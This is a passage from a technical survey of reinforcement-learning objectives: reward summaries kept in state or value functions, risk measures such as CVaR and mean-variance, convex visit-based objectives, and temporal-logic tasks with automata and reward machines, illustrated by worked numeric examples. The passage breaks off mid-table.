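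A short summary of the rewards can also be enough for other objectives. For example, an agent can maximise the second-largest reward if it remembers its two largest rewards so far, although no update that keeps one value per state can do this.

The amount of information to carry can also depend on whether the calculation runs forwards or backwards. A discounted sum can be computed backwards from the last reward with one number, which is multiplied by γ at each step before the next reward is added. Computing it forwards takes two numbers, the total so far and the current power of γ. Nägele and colleagues describe Cui and Yu's objectives as a special case of their own, but their formula applies the operation to the latest reward last, whereas Cui and Yu's update applies it to the earliest reward last. The order makes no difference to an undiscounted minimum, maximum or harmonic mean. For other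 operations, there may be no short summary of the past rewards even when a single number summarizes the future ones.

### A discounted maximum

Veviurko and colleagues use the same kind of memory to maximise the expected discounted maximum, max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …). They leave the rewards unchanged and give the value function an extra input y, the largest reward so far. Discounting makes a later reward less valuable, so they divide y by γ at every step to keep the comparison fair. With γ = 0.9, an earlier reward of 2 becomes 2.22 one step later, since a new reward has to exceed 2.22 to be worth more than 2 after discounting. The Bellman equation for a given policy becomes

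v(s, y) = γ · E[max(y′, v(s′, y′))], where y′ = max(r, y)/γ

Veviurko and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction with factor γ, even when outcomes are random. The agent starts with y = 0, which requires non-negative rewards. In the special case of the maximum, Nägele and colleagues consider the two methods effectively equivalent. In practice, the method of Nägele and colleagues works with an unmodified algorithm, while Veviurko and colleagues had to rewrite the update rules of the algorithms they used. The rescaled y can become large, and a neural network has to handle the whole range. At γ = 0.9, for example, a y of 2 grows to about 16 after 20 steps without a larger reward.

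### Control, portfolio and optimisation experiments

In their control experiment, Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in random wind. The objective was the usual sum of landing rewards minus c times the highest speed during the flight. They compared this with an ordinary sum that subtracted c times the squared speed at every step. They trained five agents for each of several values of c, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, for both objectives. At the same level of landing reward, the agents trained on the highest speed consistently kept that speed lower. This is expected, since the other agents had a different objective, but it shows that agents can be trained on the highest speed directly, and that this can work better than the substitute a designer would use if restricted to sums.

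The portfolio experiment maximised the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. The agent divided its money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. In each of ten overlapping periods, Nägele and colleagues trained agents on five years of data, picked the one that did best in the next year and tested it on the year after that. Earlier methods rewarded the agent with an approximation called the differential Sharpe ratio. Training on the exact ratio instead raised the Sharpe ratio from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years, but the agents overfitted, and in the test years they scored 0.51, compared with 0.53 for agents trained on the approximation.

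In the other experiments, the agent searches by changing an object step by step, and only the version with the lowest score counts. If the score goes from 10 to 12 to 7 to 9, the ordinary rewards are −2, 5 and −2, for a total of 1. The new rewards are 0, 3 and 0, for a total of 3, which is the improvement from 10 to 7. The agent no longer loses anything by making the object temporarily worse, and doesn't have to learn when to stop.

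On ZX-diagrams, which represent quantum processes as graphs, PPO with the new rewards reached the best performance in about half as many training steps as ordinary PPO. Nägele and colleagues also tested both methods on ten tasks in designing quantum programs. They trained ten agents per method on each task and averaged the improvement in cost over all of training. On the five tasks of finding error-correcting codes, the two methods were within 0.3% of each other. On the five tasks of preparing quantum states, PPO with the new rewards did 3% to 62% better.

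In a comparison with Cui and Yu's update, agents crossed small grids with random but fixed rewards, trying to maximise the minimum reward on their path. Cui and Yu's simpler update should be enough here because the problem is deterministic. Over 30 grids, the method with memory still did slightly better on average and learned equally fast, so the extra state information did no visible harm on problems of this size.

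### Tang et al.: a summary of the future

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang et al., 2025) keeps the state and rewards unchanged and puts the summary in the value function. It defines an objective by an initial summary for an empty list, an update ▷ that adds one reward to the front of the list, and a final function that turns the summary into a score. For the mean, the summary is a count and a total, both starting at 0. The update adds 1 to the count and r to the total, and the final function divides the total by the count. For the list 4, 2, 6, starting from the last reward, the summaries are (1, 6), (2, 8) and (3, 12), so the mean is 4.

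A policy produces its rewards one at a time, and the update also consumes them one at a time, so the two processes can run together without anyone storing the list. In a deterministic system, this leads to a Bellman equation for the summary τ of the rewards that follow a state:

τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′)

At a terminal state, τ is the initial summary. The value of a state is the final function applied to τ(s). If the summary is the discounted sum and the final function returns its input unchanged, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Cui and Yu's method is the case where the summary is a single number and a better future never makes the result worse.

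Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution if the update is a contraction. The updates for the discounted sum, discounted minimum and discounted maximum are contractions. The update for the undiscounted minimum is not, and under the usual distance neither is the update for the count needed to compute a mean, since two counts that differ by 1 still differ by 1 after the update. As before, this isn't a problem if every episode must end within a fixed number of steps.

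The measure of distance also matters because different summaries can give the same value. For example, if the objective is the range of the rewards (the largest minus the smallest), a largest reward of 5 and a smallest of 3 give a value of 2, and so do 2 and 0. But adding an earlier reward of 1 makes the ranges 4 and 2. In the algorithm that Tang and colleagues list for their robot experiments, training compares only the final values, so a network could fit those values and still pass a wrong summary to the preceding state.

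### When the best future depends on the past

Tang and colleagues choose actions by replacing the summary under a given policy with the best summary over all actions. Their theorem about the resulting equation assumes that a single policy is optimal from every state, which isn't always true, even when nothing is random.

Suppose the objective is the mean reward. The agent receives 0 on its way to state M, where it chooses between one final reward of 6 and three rewards of 5. Counting only the rewards after M, the single reward is better, with a mean of 6 rather than 5. But the three rewards are better from the start, because including the 0 gives them a mean of 3.75, while the single reward's mean falls to 3. No policy that depends only on the current state can therefore be optimal from both the start and M.

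The Q-learning algorithm in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* partly allows for this. When it updates the value of the first action, it includes the reward of 0 before comparing the futures, so it picks the three rewards of 5 and calculates a value of 3.75. But when the agent arrives at M, it compares the futures alone and takes the single 6, so it ends up with a mean of 3 instead of the 3.75 given by its value function.

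With Nägele and colleagues' method, the state at M includes the count of 1 and the total of 0. The single reward raises the mean by 3 and the three rewards raise it by 3.75, so the agent chooses correctly. This summary of the past records the information on which the choice should depend. A summary of the future, which describes what will follow a given choice, is enough for monotonic objectives such as sums, minima and maxima in a deterministic system with a fixed number of steps.

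Random outcomes make the problem worse. Tang and colleagues replace the summary with a probability distribution over summaries, which correctly describes what a fixed policy will achieve. They leave the convergence of these updates, including the ones that choose actions, to future work. They note that even for discounted sums, the update that chooses the best action isn't a contraction under any measure of distance between distributions. Their PPO agents don't use distributions, and maximise a function of expected rewards instead of the expected value of the function. This overrates the risky option in the gamble, as Cui and Yu's update does.

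Tang and colleagues defend this as a different but useful objective. For safety, this defence has the same weakness as it did for Cui and Yu's update. Knowing the distributions alone wouldn't fix the choice either, because at the second step of the gamble, the agent would know that the risky option gives 0 or 2, but not that its earlier reward of 1 makes the 2 worth no more than a 1.

### Tang et al.'s experiments

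Tang and colleagues first ran Q-learning on a 3 × 4 grid with small penalties along the way and a reward at the goal. Agents that maximised the discounted maximum reward ignored the penalties and took short paths, while those that maximised the minimum reward avoided the cells with larger penalties. They then trained a simulated lander, a one-legged robot and a four-legged robot with five objectives and four random seeds each.

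The minimum made the lander descend cautiously and reduced the risk of a crash, but both robots fell over. For the one-legged robot, the lowest reward usually came from the cost of using its motors, so the agent stopped using them. Falling also ends the episode, which leaves fewer rewards that could lower the minimum. The minimum therefore protects only against events that the reward function scores as bad. A designer who wants to prevent falls has to give falling a low reward or keep the episode running afterwards. Subtracting the variance from the sum kept the lander in the air until the run ended, because both landing and crashing bring extreme rewards.

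The portfolio experiment used the same market data as Nägele and colleagues. Tang and colleagues report these Sharpe ratios on the test years, as averages over five seeds:

| Method | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tang et al. | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Nägele et al. | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 | 1.22 |

The difference between the first two is only about 1.2 times its standard error if the five seeds are independent, so it could be chance. Tang and colleagues also tuned PPO's settings for their own experiment. The result shows that their method can work on a difficult objective, but it is weak evidence that a summary of the future is better than one of the past. They report that their method was the best or close to it in eight of the ten test years.

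### The target and the hazard

For reach-always-avoid, the natural summary is the best target margin and the worst safety margin so far. Let f be the smaller of the two. The table shows Nägele and colleagues' rewards for the four routes.

| Route | f after each step | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B | −1, 2, 2, −1 | −1, 3, 0, −3 | −1 |
| C | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |
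| D | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |

Route C wins with the only positive total. Route B gains 3 when it reaches the target but loses 3 when it enters the hazard. The task is now an ordinary sum problem, and the designer doesn't have to choose any weights or penalties. Reach-reach works the same way if the summary contains the best margin so far for each of the two targets. An agent between the targets can then turn left or right depending on which one it has already visited.

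Tang and colleagues' method can also represent this score if each step supplies both margins. The summary would be the best target margin and the worst safety margin still to come. The method correctly scores any given policy in a deterministic system, but it can't always find the best one because the conflict between two futures described in the previous section remains.

With random outcomes, the total in Nägele and colleagues' method is the expected value of f, which is correct but may not be what a safety engineer wants. A coin toss between A and D is now worth −1, as it should be, since it fails either way. But a coin toss between a route that succeeds with f = 5 and one that crashes with f = −1 is worth 2, so the agent prefers it to C. As in earlier sections, the designer can maximise the probability of success instead, with f equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The summary then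 shrinks to two flags, one for the target and one for the hazard. (Methods based on temporal logic build such flags automatically, with automata.)

If C is unavailable, both versions of f rank the other three routes equally, although only D is safe. Breaking the tie requires a penalty for entering the hazard, which brings back the problem of choosing how large the penalty should be.

Neither paper tests several rewards together with a safety requirement. Nägele and colleagues' lander experiment comes closest. Its objective combines landing rewards with the worst speed, but a good enough landing can make up for a high speed. Tang and colleagues list constraints and safe, multi-objective control as future work. Sharpless and colleagues' reachability methods, which a later section covers, include past margins in the state for this purpose.

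### What the memory costs

The most obvious drawback is a larger state space. With ten levels for each of the two margins, a table needs up to 100 times as many states, though a neural network needs only two more inputs. Every additional target or separately tracked hazard adds another number, and the agent has to learn how to act for each combination, because the same position may present quite different problems depending on the agent's past.

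The rewards are also zero at most steps. On route C, the agent gets no further reward after reaching the target, and no credit before then for keeping a wide safety margin. Nägele and colleagues found that learning was slow at first in searches with many hundreds of steps. They suspect that the agent mostly made the cost worse early in training and so received almost no reward. They suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them. Signed distances can help with reach-always-avoid, because f then rises when the agent gets closer to the target than before, unless its worst safety margin is already the smaller number.

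Someone also has to design the summary, which is easy for a minimum or a mean but takes more thought for a task with several stages. If the summary leaves out something relevant, the convergence guarantees no longer apply.

The agent needs the summary after training too. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose state includes past rewards must either keep receiving rewards after deployment or use a learned model to predict them. For an aircraft, this means measuring its margins throughout the flight. If it missed a reading, its recorded worst margin could be too optimistic.

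Discounting is the easiest problem to overlook. The rewards add up to f only if γ = 1, and many standard algorithms use a smaller γ by default. Nägele and colleagues present their theory for undiscounted episodes and say that extending it to discounting is straightforward, but discounting the new rewards changes the objective. Suppose the four routes were longer, and B entered the hazard 150 steps after its first state. With γ = 0.99, B's total would be −1 + 3 × 0.99 − 3 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 1.31, and C's would be −1 + 2 × 0.99², or about 0.96. The agent would choose B, and the positive total would wrongly indicate success.

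A small change to the rewards corrects the sign of their discounted sum. If the reward at each step is γ times the new value of f, minus the old value, the discounted rewards over T steps add up to γᵀ times the final f. This sum is positive exactly when the final f is, and it ranks policies correctly if all episodes have the same length. However, like Cui and Yu's discounted minimum, it approaches zero in long episodes.

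Similar choices arise when the state records how much of a cost budget remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues (2022) in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget, to try to guarantee that the constraint is met. The 2026 paper instead adjusts the reward by the change in a smooth function of the recorded total. These changes are bounded and largely cancel when summed, and the paper uses this to bound both the lost reward and the constraint violation.

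## Objectives on the spread of outcomes and on the states visited

Most of the methods so far change how an agent combines the rewards within one run, then average the result over all possible runs. Two other families of objectives change the averaging. The first scores the whole distribution of returns, where the return is the total reward of a run. The second scores how often, on average, the agent is in each state.

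A policy can have a high average return despite rare disasters, which is one reason to look beyond the average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues estimated that even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

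### Expected utility

Under an expected-utility objective, the agent maximises E[f(G)], the average of a function f applied to the return G of each run. If f is the square root, for example, a sure return of 40 has a utility of 6.3 and a coin toss between 100 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers the sure return.

A step function can express a deadline or a resource limit. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, give the example of a lunar rover that has to reach a site before it runs out of energy. Here f is 1 if the rover stays within its energy limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose one route uses 5 units of energy and another uses 3 or 9 with equal probability. With 6 units left, the rover should take the first route, which always succeeds. With 4 left, only the second route can succeed. The best route therefore depends on how much energy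 the rover has already used, so the state has to include the accumulated return.

Exponential utilities are an exception. If f(G) = −e^(−kG) for a positive k, a past return P multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same factor, e^(−kP), so it can't change which future is best. A larger k gives bad outcomes more weight. With k = 10, a 2% chance of losing 1 is as bad as a certain loss of 0.61.

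Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps, the mean and the exponential utilities are essentially the only continuous objectives that an agent can always optimise step by step from the current state alone. For any such objective, adding the same past reward to two futures must not reverse their order, and neither must mixing both with the same third future. The second condition is the independence condition from the reward hypothesis.

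This result also applies to distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of future returns. Knowing the distribution doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that an agent without memory of the past can optimise exactly. Discounting shrinks the set further, because an exponential utility then requires a different k at each step.

### Mean and variance

A mean-variance objective is the average return minus a constant c times the return's variance, which is its average squared distance from the average. Marthe and colleagues note that the variance of a fixed policy's return is easy to compute step by step. Choosing the best policy is harder, because the right choice can depend on what would have happened if random events had turned out differently.

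Suppose c = 1 and half of all runs end with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent can accept or refuse a free reward of 3. Accepting gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, for a score of −0.75. Refusing gives 0 in every run, for a score of 0. The best policy is therefore to refuse the free reward, because the variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. (Tang and colleagues' lander stayed in the air for a similar reason.)

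Adding the accumulated return to the state doesn't settle this choice by itself, since that return is 0 when the agent decides. What is missing is a reference point b. The variance is the smallest possible value of E[(G − b)²], which gives

mean − c · variance = max over b of E[G − c(G − b)²]

For a fixed b, the right-hand side is an expected utility, which the agent can maximise if it knows its accumulated return. The designer can solve this problem for many values of b and keep the best policy.

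### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean at α = 1 and the worst possible outcome at α = 0 (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*). For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest.

Suppose a route enters the hazard with probability 0.02, and entering it incurs a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.02. The worst 5% of runs consist of the 2% that enter the hazard and another 3% that don't, so the CVaR at the 5% level is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The worst 1% of runs all enter the hazard, so the CVaR at the 1% level is 1.

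If the cost is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the CVaR at level α is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0.4 at the 5% level therefore means requiring p to be at most 2%. This limits the risk but doesn't rule the hazard out. A CVaR limit of zero does make its probability zero, but so does a limit of zero on the expected cost.

A small α also makes an agent that minimises only CVaR indifferent between very different risks. At the 1% level, a 2% chance and a 90% chance of entering the hazard both have a CVaR of 1.

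CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity. Suppose one policy spends 50 steps in the hazard in 1% of runs, and another spends one step there in half of all runs. Both average 0.5 steps in the hazard per run, but their CVaRs at the 1% level are 50 and 1.

In a deterministic system, each of the four routes has only one possible return, so its CVaR equals its mean at every level. If the return is the sum of the margins, an agent that maximises CVaR still chooses A or D. The designer first needs a score that is high only for success, such as the previous section's minimum of the best target margin and the worst safety margin. CVaR can then help when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can choose between route C, which scores 1, and a gamble that scores 5 with probability 0.98 and otherwise crashes and scores −1.

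| Option | Average score | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 4.88 | 2.6 | −1 |
| Route C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers C at the 1% level but takes the gamble at the 5% level. If the gamble's crash probability falls to 0.1%, its CVaR at the 1% level rises to 4.4, and the agent takes the gamble at that level too. For any α above 0, if a crash is rare enough, a good result in the other runs can make up for it.

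### How to optimise CVaR

CVaR fails the independence condition, so the agent can't optimise it directly with a Bellman update. But it can be written in terms of a threshold η:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(0, η − G)] }

For a fixed η, the agent has to minimise its average shortfall below η, which is an expected-utility problem. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott added the accumulated return to the state, so that the agent needs no other memory, then solved the problem for each η and picked the best η. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that, for a class of risk measures applied to the total cost, some optimal policy depends on the past only through the accumulated cost.

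*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) argues that Bäuerle and Ott's method has two drawbacks. The agent receives no reward until the end of the run, which makes learning slow. The method's Bellman update also contains no reward, only the discounted value of the next state, so any bounded first guess at the values shrinks towards 0 everywhere. The update finds the correct values only if the first guess belongs to a restricted set of unbounded functions, which is hard to ensure with a neural network.

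Muni and colleagues instead penalize the agent for each increase in its shortfall as soon as it happens. Suppose the threshold is −2, there is no discounting, and the rewards are −1 and −2. The accumulated return is −1 after the first step and −3 after the second, so the shortfall is 0 and then 1, and the agent receives 0 and then −1. Their method uses the same idea as Nägele and colleagues' rewards, with the correction for discounting from the previous section.

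The new update is a contraction with factor γ and converges to the correct values from any bounded first guess. To make the calculation finite, Muni and colleagues round the accumulated return to a grid and prove bounds on the resulting error. A single run of their algorithm produces policies for every risk level.

Some widely used alternatives are less reliable. One stores a risk level between 0 and 1 in the state instead of the accumulated return. Hau and colleagues prove that this works for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when the agent also chooses its actions, however fine the grid of risk levels. The method lets the agent choose a separate policy for each way of distributing the risk among the next states, but the agent has to commit to one policy for all of them, so the calculated CVaR can be higher than any policy achieves. Hau and colleagues say this error affects applications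 such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

Another alternative applies CVaR to the outcomes of each step in turn. This has a simple Bellman equation but does not measure the CVaR of the total. If each of ten steps carries an independent 2% risk of a loss of 1, applying CVaR at the 5% level to every step gives 10 × 0.4 = 4, while the average total loss in the worst 5% of runs is about 1.34. An agent trained this way can therefore be far too cautious.

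### Planning with whole distributions

Ávila Pires and colleagues provide a more general method. For each combination of state and accumulated return (the "stock"), the planner stores a distribution of future returns. At each update, it computes each action's distribution of future returns, adds the stock, and keeps the action whose resulting distribution has the best score.

This works with a fixed number of steps and no discounting if the objective meets a condition similar to independence. The condition is that if one policy scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does so when the starting point is random. Every expected utility meets this condition. The table summarises what an agent needs for each objective in this setting.

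| Objective | Current state is enough? | With the accumulated return |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Not needed |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Not needed |
| Other expected utilities | No | Solvable |
| Mean minus c × variance | No | Solvable with a search over b |
| CVaR | No | Solvable with a search over η |
| "Never a negative return" | No | Solvable |

The last objective is 1 if the return has zero probability of being negative, and 0 otherwise. If the only rewards are −1 for each step in the hazard, this means never entering the hazard. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward function can reproduce this objective, even when the state includes the stock, because it isn't an expected utility. Their planner can still optimise it, but a one-in-a-million risk of a crash scores the same as a certain crash, so the objective gives no guidance where perfect safety is impossible.

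The guarantees are weaker for endless, discounted problems. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing, and the objective is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability, because the discounted reward will still be positive. The planner may therefore wait at every step, so that the agent never collects the reward. An agent that maximises its probability of reaching a target could delay reaching it in the same way. To rule this out, Ávila Pires and colleagues require f to be Lipschitz, which excludes step functions.

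The stock can also be a list of totals, so the method can handle several targets and hazards. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest minimising the expected amount by which the totals violate a set of constraints. For reach-always-avoid, the totals can be the number of steps in the target, which must be at least 1, and the number in the hazard, which must be 0. Routes A and B violate the hazard constraint by 1, D violates the target constraint by 1, and C violates neither.

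An expected violation of zero means the agent accomplishes the task with probability one. Each further target or hazard adds one total and one constraint, so the same approach handles reach-reach tasks. The totals must be undiscounted, because with γ = 0.99 a single visit to the target after 15 steps would count as only 0.86 and fall short of 1. If no policy is certain to succeed, the designer again must decide how much a missed target matters compared with a step in the hazard.

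Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network version for expected utilities and tested it in small grid worlds and the video game Pong. In Pong, one trained agent could reach different requested scores when they changed only its starting stock.

### Scoring expected visits

The second family of objectives depends on the expected number of visits to each state, or the expected share of time spent there. The ordinary objective multiplies each state's expected visits by its reward and adds up the results. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) replaces this sum with a convex function of the visits, which the agent minimises. This is equivalent to maximising a concave function, so additional visits to a state typically bring less and less benefit. Such an objective can reward an agent for exploring evenly or for visiting the same states as an expert.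 Constrained MDPs are a special case.

Other work applies a concave function to the long-run averages of several rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2023) uses such a function to share resources fairly among users, for example in a mobile-phone network. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* (Cheung, 2019) includes tasks in which each average has its own target or the agent must visit each state with a given frequency.

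The standard Bellman equation fails here because it needs a fixed reward for each state and action, but the benefit of another visit depends on how often the policy visits every state. Zahavy and colleagues show that no fixed reward is enough in general. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but spreading visits evenly may require a random policy.

The solution is to replace the curved function with a straight-line approximation, solve the resulting ordinary problem, and repeat:

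1. Calculate the average visits of all the policies found so far.
2. For each state, measure how much the objective would improve with slightly more visits, and use this slope as the reward.
3. Find the best policy for these rewards with a standard algorithm.
4. Add this policy to the collection and return to step 1.

Suppose a base station can serve one of two users at each step and maximises log x + log y, where x and y are the users' shares of its time. The slopes of this objective are 1/x and 1/y. If the first three policies serve user 1 and the fourth serves user 2, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the slopes are 1.33 and 4. The fifth policy serves user 2 because that slope is larger, which changes the shares to 0.6 and 0.4 and the slopes to 1.67 and 2.5. A sixth policy that also serves user 2 makes the shares equal.

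The solution is the average of these policies, not the last one. Zahavy and colleagues show that, with suitable algorithms, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Agarwal and Aggarwal prove a similar rate in the number of steps for an agent that must learn about the environment as it goes. They report that their algorithms did much better than conventional ones at fair scheduling in mobile networks and queues.

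Switching between policies can waste time if the agent has to travel. In one of Cheung's examples, an agent should divide its time equally between two places, and moving from one to the other takes two steps. If it stays for one step each time, it spends only a sixth of its time in each place. If it stays for ten steps, the share rises to about 42%, and with 100 steps it is 49%. An agent that updates its rewards after every step switches too soon, because a single step in one place makes the other look better. Cheung therefore keeps the rewards fixed until the slopes have changed by a certain total amount.

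### Why expected visits don't show whether the agent arrived

Suppose a run has two steps. One policy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to spend both steps in the target or both outside it. Another always spends one step in the target and one outside. The expected number of steps in the target is one under both policies, as is the expected number outside, so any function of these two expected counts gives both policies the same score. But the first policy reaches the target with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 1.

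With several targets, the gap can be even larger. An agent that visits one of two targets, chosen by a coin toss, has an expected 0.5 visits to each but never reaches both in the same run. Another agent that visits both targets in half of its runs and neither in the rest has the same expected visits, but reaches both with probability 0.5.

This can also affect the four routes. Let the score be the expected number of steps in the target, capped at 1, minus the expected number of steps in the hazard. This function is concave. Route C scores 1 and the others score 0. If C is unavailable, the agent can take A with probability ⅓ and D with probability ⅔. This gives an expected one step in the target and ⅓ of a step in the hazard, so the score is ⅔ even though every run fails.

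As before, adding a first-arrival flag to the state solves the problem for a single target. But the objective is then an ordinary sum of rewards, so the concave function is no longer needed.

Expected visits work better for hazards. If the expected total number of visits to a hazard is zero, the agent enters it with probability zero, as with a cost budget of zero. This also holds for several hazards at once and for discounted visits. It doesn't hold for long-run averages, because an agent that enters a hazard once and then avoids it forever still has a long-run average of zero.

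Long-run averages suit recurring tasks better, such as a patrol that must keep returning to several places. Cheung scores the averages that the agent actually achieves in a single long run, so choosing one place at random at the start and staying there doesn't count as visiting them all. However, Cheung's guarantee assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover tasks where the agent can crash and not recover.

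## Temporal-logic objectives

In several earlier sections, reach-always-avoid became manageable once the state contained one flag for the target and another for the hazard, but the designer had to invent these flags. Temporal logic provides a general language for writing such tasks as formulas, and software can derive the necessary memory from the formula.

### Eventually, always and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes endless sequences of states. It starts from basic statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the agent is in the target", and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and three main temporal operators:

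- F φ ("eventually φ"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always φ"): φ is true at every step from now on.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ is true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it.

"Until" is enough to define "eventually" (F) and "always" (G), as Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. F φ means "true until φ", and G φ means "not eventually not φ".

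Let t mean that the agent is in the target and h that it is in the hazard. The table lists the three tasks and the routes that accomplish each one, assuming every route stays in its last state forever.

| Task | Formula | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | (not h) U t | B and C |
| Reach-always-avoid | F t and G (not h) | C |
| Reach-reach | F t₁ and F t₂ | Requires a second target |

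The operators can also be nested. F(t₁ and F t₂) means reaching the first target and then the second, and G F t means returning to the target again and again. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes the task of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it as F G up, which means that from some moment on the pendulum always stays up.

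The usual objective is the probability that the whole run satisfies the formula. This treats the target and the hazard as separate conditions and needs no weights. But, as in earlier sections, a crash is no worse under this objective than a failure to arrive.

### Turning the formula into memory

A standard way to learn such a task is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves from one to another according to what is true at each step. For reach-reach, it has four states:

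| Current state | Agent enters target 1 | Agent enters target 2 | Agent is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Only 1 | Only 2 | Neither |
| Only 1 | Only 1 | Both | Only 1 |
| Only 2 | Both | Only 2 | Only 2 |
| Both (accepting) | Both | Both | Both |

The agent's policy then depends on the pair (environment state, automaton state), so an agent between the two targets can tell which way to go. These pairs form a new MDP, called the product. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) notes that nobody has to construct the product in advance, because the agent can update the automaton state after each step.

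If n targets can be visited in any order, the automaton needs one state for each subset of visited targets, or 2ⁿ states in total. Ten targets need 1,024 states, and twenty need more than a million. If the order is fixed, n + 1 states are enough. A hazard adds only one state, "failed", which the automaton never leaves. With ten targets, a neural network can take ten yes-or-no inputs, one per target, instead of 1,024 states, but it still has to learn what to do in each situation.

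For reach-always-avoid, the automaton has three states: "not yet reached", "reached" and "failed". Only "reached" is accepting, but a single visit to it isn't enough, since route B visits it and then fails. A Büchi automaton therefore requires a run to visit accepting states infinitely often, which route C does and route B doesn't.

The next step is to turn acceptance into rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes a scheme that Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. On each visit to an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ₁, and later rewards are multiplied by γ₁. On each visit to any other state, it receives nothing, and later rewards are multiplied by γ₂. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns a total of 1, counted from when it enters them.

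With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.999, route C has a value of 0.999² = 0.998, because it spends two steps outside the target first. Route B has a value of 0.999 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.02, and A and D have a value of 0. This ranking is correct, but the agent can still choose the wrong route if a crash comes late. If B spent 500 steps in "reached" before entering the hazard, its value would be 0.992. If C also took ten steps outside the target before arriving, its value would be 0.990, and the agent would choose B. The scheme matches the formula only in the limit as the two factors approach 1.

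Some formulas also require the agent to guess. The formula F G up, for example, requires a pendulum to eventually stay up forever. No finite period of balancing proves that it will, so the automaton can't detect when the permanent balancing has begun. In the type of automaton that Jackermeier and colleagues use, the agent has an extra action to declare that the pendulum will stay up from now on. If the pendulum falls after that, the run fails.

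### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward at each transition. It has a set of states, a starting state, and rules for the next state and the reward. The designer can derive it from a formula or write it directly. The first-arrival flag in the section on sums was in effect a reward machine with three states that gave a reward of 1 on arrival and −1 for a crash after arrival.

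Writing the machine directly allows partial credit. For reach-reach, the designer could give a reward of 0.5 for each new target instead of 1 at the end, so that the agent learns something from runs in which it finds only one. However, the designer can easily prescribe too much. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that the best policy for the machine, which is what learning finds, may not be the best for the task. Suppose target 1 is five steps to the left of the agent and target 2 is two steps to the right. A machine that rewards only visiting 1 and then 2 leads to a path of 12 steps, although the opposite order takes 9.

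Varricchione and colleagues avoid this by generating the machine from all the plans that achieve the goal. In one of their examples, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed, and can collect the materials in either order. They prove that the best policy under such a machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. The drawback is again memory use, because the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the planning model.

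### Scoring how strongly a run succeeds

LTL discards the sizes of the margins. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps them. Its basic statements are inequalities such as r > 0, and its temporal operators can carry time limits. It also gives each run a number, called the robustness score, which follows from the formula by these rules:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| r > 0 | The current value of r |
| Not φ | Minus the score of φ |
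| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two scores |
| Eventually φ | The largest score of φ from now on |
| Always φ | The smallest score of φ from now on |
| φ until ψ | The largest value, over all steps k, of the smaller of ψ's score at k and φ's lowest score up to k |

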